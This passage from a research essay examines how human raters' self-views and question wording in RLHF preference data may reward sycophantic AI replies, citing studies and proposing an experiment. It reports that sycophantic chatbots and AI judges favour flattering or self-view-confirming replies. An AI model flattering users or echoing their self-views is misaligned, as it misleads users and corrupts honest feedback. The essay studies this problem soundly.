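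For a user who thinks she behaved well, both definitions usually apply to the same reply. Like Omar, she has reason to rate affirmation highly on every question. One would expect a sample of such people to show the similar gaps in quality and trust that Cheng and colleagues found, so those results don't count against the crossfire. The conflict should appear among users who think they behaved badly.

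Some of their participants probably had doubts about their own conduct. After the live conversations, people rated how far they had been in the right on a seven-point scale. The published difference of 1.04 points, a 25 per cent increase, implies averages of about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. An average close to the midpoint suggests that many thought they were at least partly in the wrong. But they gave these ratings after hearing the chatbot's opinion, so we can't tell from them whether that opinion matched what the user already thought.

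To study consistency, researchers need to compare people whose self-views differ, and they need to record those self-views before the assistant responds because conversations with sycophantic chatbots can change them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable change of this kind after three weeks.

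None of the four main studies reports such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the average advantage of agreeable replies comes from favourability and how much from consistency. Kwang and Swann raised the same problem about studies of praise. Cheng and colleagues recorded personality, attitudes to AI and demographic traits, but list no measure of how people saw themselves beforehand. Yu and Rau's participants judged replies to other people's conflicts. Naveed and Fain asked the policy group for their opinions and confidence in advance, but an opinion about plastics is not a self-view. They did ask the email group to rate their own English (37 of the 198 people put themselves at intermediate level or below), but they report no ratings of the assistant from that group.

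The three-week study comes closest to having the missing data. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how favourably people compared themselves with others before and after the three weeks, to look for changes in self-view. They have published their data, and with about 340 people in each condition, researchers could check whether those with lower opinions of themselves found the sycophantic assistant just as comforting but less helpful. However, a general comparison with other people is only loosely related to advice about one quarrel, since someone can think well of herself and still know that she treated her sister badly.

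Researchers could test for the crossfire more closely by first asking people how far they thought they were in the wrong, then randomly assigning them to an assistant that affirmed or criticised them. Participants would then rate separately how the reply made them feel and how accurate it was. If the crossfire extends to AI, people who thought they were in the wrong would feel better after affirmation but rate criticism as more accurate.

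## Whether "which is better" and "which is accurate" get different answers from raters

Preference raters are people whose comparisons or scores help train or test a model. Developers usually show them two replies to the same message and ask which is better, rather than how a reply felt or how accurate it was. This is an overall-preference question, which asks which reply is better, or which they prefer, without naming a criterion. An accuracy question asks which reply is more accurate or correct. If Shrauger was right about feelings and beliefs, the two questions could produce different training data from the same people and replies.

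### How raters' choices train a model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual RLHF method in three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers. They then collect raters' comparisons of replies and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores each reply. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

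Developers fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If three-quarters of raters choose A, d is about 1.1. The score doesn't show why they chose A, so compliments earn the same reward whether raters pick them for being pleasant or for being correct.

Random differences between raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared bias does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters' emotional states. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, and they propose a plan for testing this. A liking for praise would also be a shared bias, since most people enjoy praise whatever they think of themselves.

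Some wordings seem to invite raters to answer based on feeling. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about the user. The instructions were: "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." A person could reasonably prefer the kinder answer. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators chose the answer they would "prefer to like or endorse", but people can like an answer without endorsing what it says.

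### The hypothesis

When replies contain feedback about the rater, the crossfire hypothesis about raters predicts that answers to "which is better" depend mainly on whether the feedback is favourable. It also predicts that a match between the feedback and the rater's self-view affects answers to "which is accurate" more than answers to "which is better".

Suppose Dana describes the party to an assistant and gets two replies, one saying she was charming and the other saying she was awkward. On the strong version of the hypothesis, she picks the compliment as better and the criticism as more accurate. On a weaker version, she picks the compliment both times, but less strongly when the question is about accuracy. Omar picks the compliment both times on either version.

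A direct test needs replies that evaluate the rater, a record of the rater's self-view made before they read the replies, and the rater's answers to both questions about the same replies. A search found no study with all three.

Several studies have some of these features. Naveed and Fain gave people feedback on their own emails, but didn't compare the two questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own questions, but the answers used personal details without necessarily evaluating anyone, and the researchers asked only about preference. In Ibrahim and colleagues' warning-label experiment, people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot, then rated its quality and objectivity separately. But they all talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so they had no critical reply to compare it with.

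### Changing only the question

The most direct evidence that wording can change preference data comes from a task without any praise or criticism. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for each move, and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared short stretches of two routes. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other had brought the vehicle closer to the destination.

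Three groups of nine people each answered a different question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers towards the path with more points so far, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making shifted them towards the path with better decisions, but by too little to rule out chance.

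The third question had a weak effect, perhaps because it asked people in these experiments to judge routes by the quality of the decisions, which they already tended to do without special instructions. An accuracy question might make little difference to AI raters for the same reason, if they already look for accuracy when asked which reply is better.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a second experiment, with ten people per question, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither new question significantly shifted answers towards the standard it was meant to encourage. The researchers had written "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle would end up, but it significantly shifted answers towards decision quality instead.

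Training worked better than rewording the question. When the researchers taught people how to calculate either of the two standards and let them practise with feedback, their answers moved clearly towards the standard they had learned. The training carried over to a different game only for the simpler standard, which was adding up the points. This suggests that asking AI raters which answer is "accurate" may affect their ratings less than teaching them what to check.

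All of this is weak evidence about people. The significance tests compare individual judgements, but those judgements came from only nine or ten people per group, each of whom made many. The players also had no stake in whether a route was good, whereas a rater reading about her own faults has a stake in what she is judging.

People can agree about equally with two sets of feedback and still prefer one overall. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with an AI's and a human's comments on ableist language when they scored them sentence by sentence. When they chose between the two sets as a whole, 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's, 23.4 per cent preferred the human's and the rest had no preference. Clearer presentation may explain the gap. The comments weren't about the participants, so their self-views probably had little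 to do with it.

### How much accuracy is already in "better"

Raters consider accuracy even when they aren't told to. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons with written reasons, 49.4 per cent of the reasons contained a word linked to correctness. The word list is broad and includes "information" and "missing", so some of these raters may have meant that an answer was too short. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) reports that correctness was also among the best predictors of which AI explanations people preferred.

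On the website LMArena, users see replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 of these votes on maths problems for which two AI judges agreed on whether each reply was correct. Only one reply was correct in about 490 cases (23 per cent), and users picked it as the winner 74 per cent of the time.

The remaining 26 per cent could include three kinds of vote. Some users may have known which answer was right but preferred the other for its style, and only these votes would clearly support the hypothesis. Others may not have known which was right, so asking them about accuracy wouldn't have helped. Jung and colleagues noticed that wrong choices came up on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. The rest may have been ties.

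Both replies were correct in 67 per cent of the cases, and users still picked a winner in 56 per cent of those. Style probably influenced many of these votes. Half of the winning replies were concise and nearly half were elaborate, so users don't seem to have shared a preferred style.

It is harder to tell what raters think about accuracy when they can't check an answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 scores from 1,396 people in the public PRISM dataset. Before rating anything, people said how much they cared about seven qualities, and "factual and informative" came a close second to helpfulness. Yet their scores were at least as strongly related to features such as length, formatting and refusal language as to rough text measures of the seven qualities.

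People in PRISM also scored factuality, but only for the reply they had already rated highest, so the data can't show whether someone thought the reply they liked less was more factual. Even if they had scored both, their general impression of a reply could have influenced its factuality score. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

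### Preferences made up on the spot

Someone who sees a reply for the first time may have no settled preference about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train AI models come from people without such a preference. Drawing on decades of survey research, they say that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind.

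Some people in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. LMArena users who voted on replies to simple greetings picked a winner 79 per cent of the time, although many of the replies were almost the same.

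Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the message and reply were identical. They judged that 57 per cent showed no real preference and 32 per cent a preference constructed on the spot. Because the cases were selected for being inconsistent, these percentages are not estimates of how common such ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is plainly better.

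If raters build their preferences from what the question brings to mind, changing the question should change the answer, which makes the crossfire hypothesis more plausible. Dana might think about comfort when asked which reply she would prefer to receive, and about other parties when asked which is accurate. Her self-view existed before the question and should be fairly stable, so her answers about accuracy should also be more stable over time than her overall preferences. Researchers could easily test this prediction.

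Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that raters may understand the same word differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. "Better" is even more open to interpretation. Two people with the same low self-view could therefore choose different replies because they were answering different questions. Asking them again would not reveal the problem if each person stuck to their own interpretation.

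Raters also change their minds at random, which makes differences between the two judgements harder to interpret. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better". If Dana picked the compliment as better on Monday and the criticism as more accurate on Thursday, that alone would be weak evidence of a crossfire, because her choice might have changed even if the question had stayed the same.

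### Flattery meant for somebody else

Whether raters reward flattery seems to depend partly on who receives it. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a language model write a more sycophantic version of each reply and asked three people to compare every pair. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI models acting as judges preferred it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

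With only 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a modest preference in either direction is possible. The raters also had to explain their choices in writing, which may have encouraged them to look past a pleasant tone. Most importantly, they were judging replies to someone else's opinion. When Cheng and colleagues had live participants discuss their own conflicts, the participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher in quality.

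Both results would make sense if people enjoy flattery mainly when it is about them. But the studies also differ in other ways, since Bharadwaj and colleagues compared effusive agreement with a more neutral reply, while Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. A single experiment could settle the matter by showing the same pairs of replies to the person who wrote the message and to strangers.

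### An accuracy question would still reward praise

Suppose a developer worries that raters are rewarding compliments and starts asking them which reply is more accurate. The speech experiment gives a rough idea of what might happen. Students with positive self-views rated praise 21.95 points more accurate than criticism, and students with negative self-views rated it 8.60 points less accurate. If 70 per cent of raters have positive self-views, as Kwang and Swann estimate for unselected samples, the average difference is:

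0.7 × 21.95 + 0.3 × (−8.60) = 15.37 − 2.58 ≈ 12.8 points

The scale runs from 5 to 45, so raters would favour praise by almost a third of its range. Criticism would score higher only if fewer than about 28 per cent of raters had positive self-views.

Praise gets higher accuracy ratings mainly because it matches what most raters think of themselves, so it could do so even if they judged accuracy purely by consistency. Favourability can raise those ratings further, since in the meta-analysis it affected them about as much as consistency did. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also cites earlier research in which people found favourable descriptions of their personality truer than unfavourable ones, and thought the people who gave them were more skilled.

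The 12.8-point figure is probably too high for ordinary raters, because the students came from the top and bottom fifths of the questionnaire scores. Most people fall in between and should react less strongly. Based on the straight-line estimate that put the break-even score near 53, praise would lead by about 7.3 points for the full pool of students, who averaged about 58.5.

If scores in the pool followed a normal curve, about three-quarters of students would be above the break-even score and would find praise more accurate. If they had to choose one comment and made no random errors, the reward model would score the compliment about 1.1 higher than the criticism. If nine in ten people chose the compliment when asked which was better overall, the difference would be about 2.2. Asking which is more accurate instead would halve the extra reward for praise, but the language model would still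 learn to give more of it.

These calculations are rough, partly because each student in the 1987 study read one evaluation instead of comparing two. The gap could also be smaller for a reply about an email or an argument than for one about social confidence. The direction of the result is more certain, because most people have fairly good opinions of themselves.

### Agreeing with a self-view does not make feedback true

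A rater can only report whether feedback seems accurate to her. Someone who underestimates her social skills may mark a correct compliment as inaccurate, and someone who overestimates them may reject a fair criticism. In the speech experiment, students' self-views were only weakly related to how they came across to observers, so ratings that follow self-views could often be wrong about the behaviour.

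Although raters favour praise on average, their differences could create a second problem. Users often reveal how they see themselves when they write to an assistant. Dana, for example, might begin by saying that she is always awkward at parties. If raters like her mark criticism as accurate and raters like Omar mark praise as accurate, a reward model could learn to favour feedback that matches the user's self-view. The language model would then learn to praise people who already think well of themselves and criticise people who already think badly of themselves, and even the criticism would be sycophantic because it would only echo the user.

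How much a rater's self-view matters depends on the subject. A rater who says she is bad at chess may have lost many games, so agreeing with her may well be right. She is probably a less reliable judge of whether her friends find her dull. Her self-view hardly matters for a tax calculation, where asking which answer is accurate mainly tests whether she can find the mistake.

### An experiment that could decide

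A proper test would vary raters' self-view, the feedback and the question separately, and compare raters' answers with an outside standard of correctness. Email writing would suit this test well. In Naveed and Fain's study, an AI grader scored people's drafts from 0 to 5 using the marking rules of an English-language exam, without knowing which assistant had given feedback. Trained human examiners could apply the same rules and would be a safer standard in a study of how people and AI systems judge each other.

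Researchers would ask a large group how well they write emails, and recruit enough people with clearly negative opinions of their writing. Each person would then write an email and see two replies of the same length, layout and politeness, one calling the email clear and courteous and the other calling it confusing and abrupt. The examiners would decide which reply was closer to the truth. Within each self-view group, the researchers would select emails so that the examiners chose the praise for half of them and the criticism for the other half.

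Half of the raters would first say which reply was better, and the other half which was more accurate. Later, each would answer the other question about the same pair. The first answers give a comparison unaffected by an earlier question, and the second answers show who switches and whether order matters. Some raters should answer the same question twice, to measure how often choices change by chance. All raters should have at least a minute to read, because Hixon and Swann found that when people had only ten seconds, their accuracy ratings hardly reflected their self-views.

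The invented percentages below show how often people would choose the praise under each of four simple hypotheses, averaged over pairs where the praise is accurate and pairs where it is not.

| Hypothesis | "Better", positive self-view | "Better", negative self-view | "More accurate", positive self-view | "More accurate", negative self-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossfire | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
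| One general impression answers both questions | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Praise wins under both questions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Raters weigh the evidence when asked about accuracy | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

Of the four hypotheses, only the crossfire hypothesis predicts that the gap between the self-view groups depends on the question. In the table, it predicts no gap for "better" and a 50-point gap for "more accurate". If raters answer both questions from one general impression, the gap is 20 points for each.

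Recognising the last pattern requires the outside standard, because an average of 50 per cent could mean either that people were guessing or that they chose whichever was right, the praise or the criticism. Comparing the two sets of pairs would show which. The comparison would also separate consistency from correctness, because the self-view would match the truth in only half of the cases.

Real results would probably mix these patterns, so the study would have to be large. Suppose the gap between the two self-view groups is 20 percentage points wider under the accuracy question. If the main measure is each person's first answer to one pair, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 160 people in each of the four combinations of self-view and question, or about 640 in total. The experiment would not show whether raters want to confirm their self-views or just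 doubt surprising claims, but developers would have the same problem in their data either way.

### What developers could ask instead

Developers could ask for separate scores instead of choosing one question, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for quality and objectivity. If a reply scored high on one and low on the other, the developer would at least know about the conflict. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, annotators answered two questions about each pair on one page, with instructions to treat them as separate judgements. This is quick, but people may still let their first answer influence the second. Putting the questions on different pages, or giving them to different raters, would reduce that risk but take more rating time.

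Developers also have to choose how to combine separate scores into a single reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scored answers on 12 features and used people's overall preferences to set each feature's weight. Extra headings and greater length received the most weight. If developers weight an accuracy score this way, they may bring back the liking for praise that the separate score was supposed to remove. To avoid that, they would have to decide for themselves how much accuracy should count.

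Asking about accuracy first and overall preference second would take almost no extra effort. In the speech experiment, praise had a much smaller effect on mood when students had answered the analytical questions first, while their accuracy ratings were the same in either order. AI raters might likewise be less swayed by a pleasant reply after thinking about whether it is correct, but I found no study that tests this. The order could also have a drawback. People with negative self-views might rate unfair criticism as accurate and then prefer it because they believe it.

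Of these options, only expert checks don't depend on what raters think of themselves. An examiner can mark Dana's email without sharing her low opinion of it, and a mathematician can catch an error that most users would miss. Experts are expensive, but AI judges would need testing before replacing them, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' AI judges favoured sycophantic replies far more often than people did.

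Experts can also help only where they have something to check. Nobody can tell how Dana came across at the party from her own account alone. A careful expert might reject both replies and prefer one that includes this caveat.
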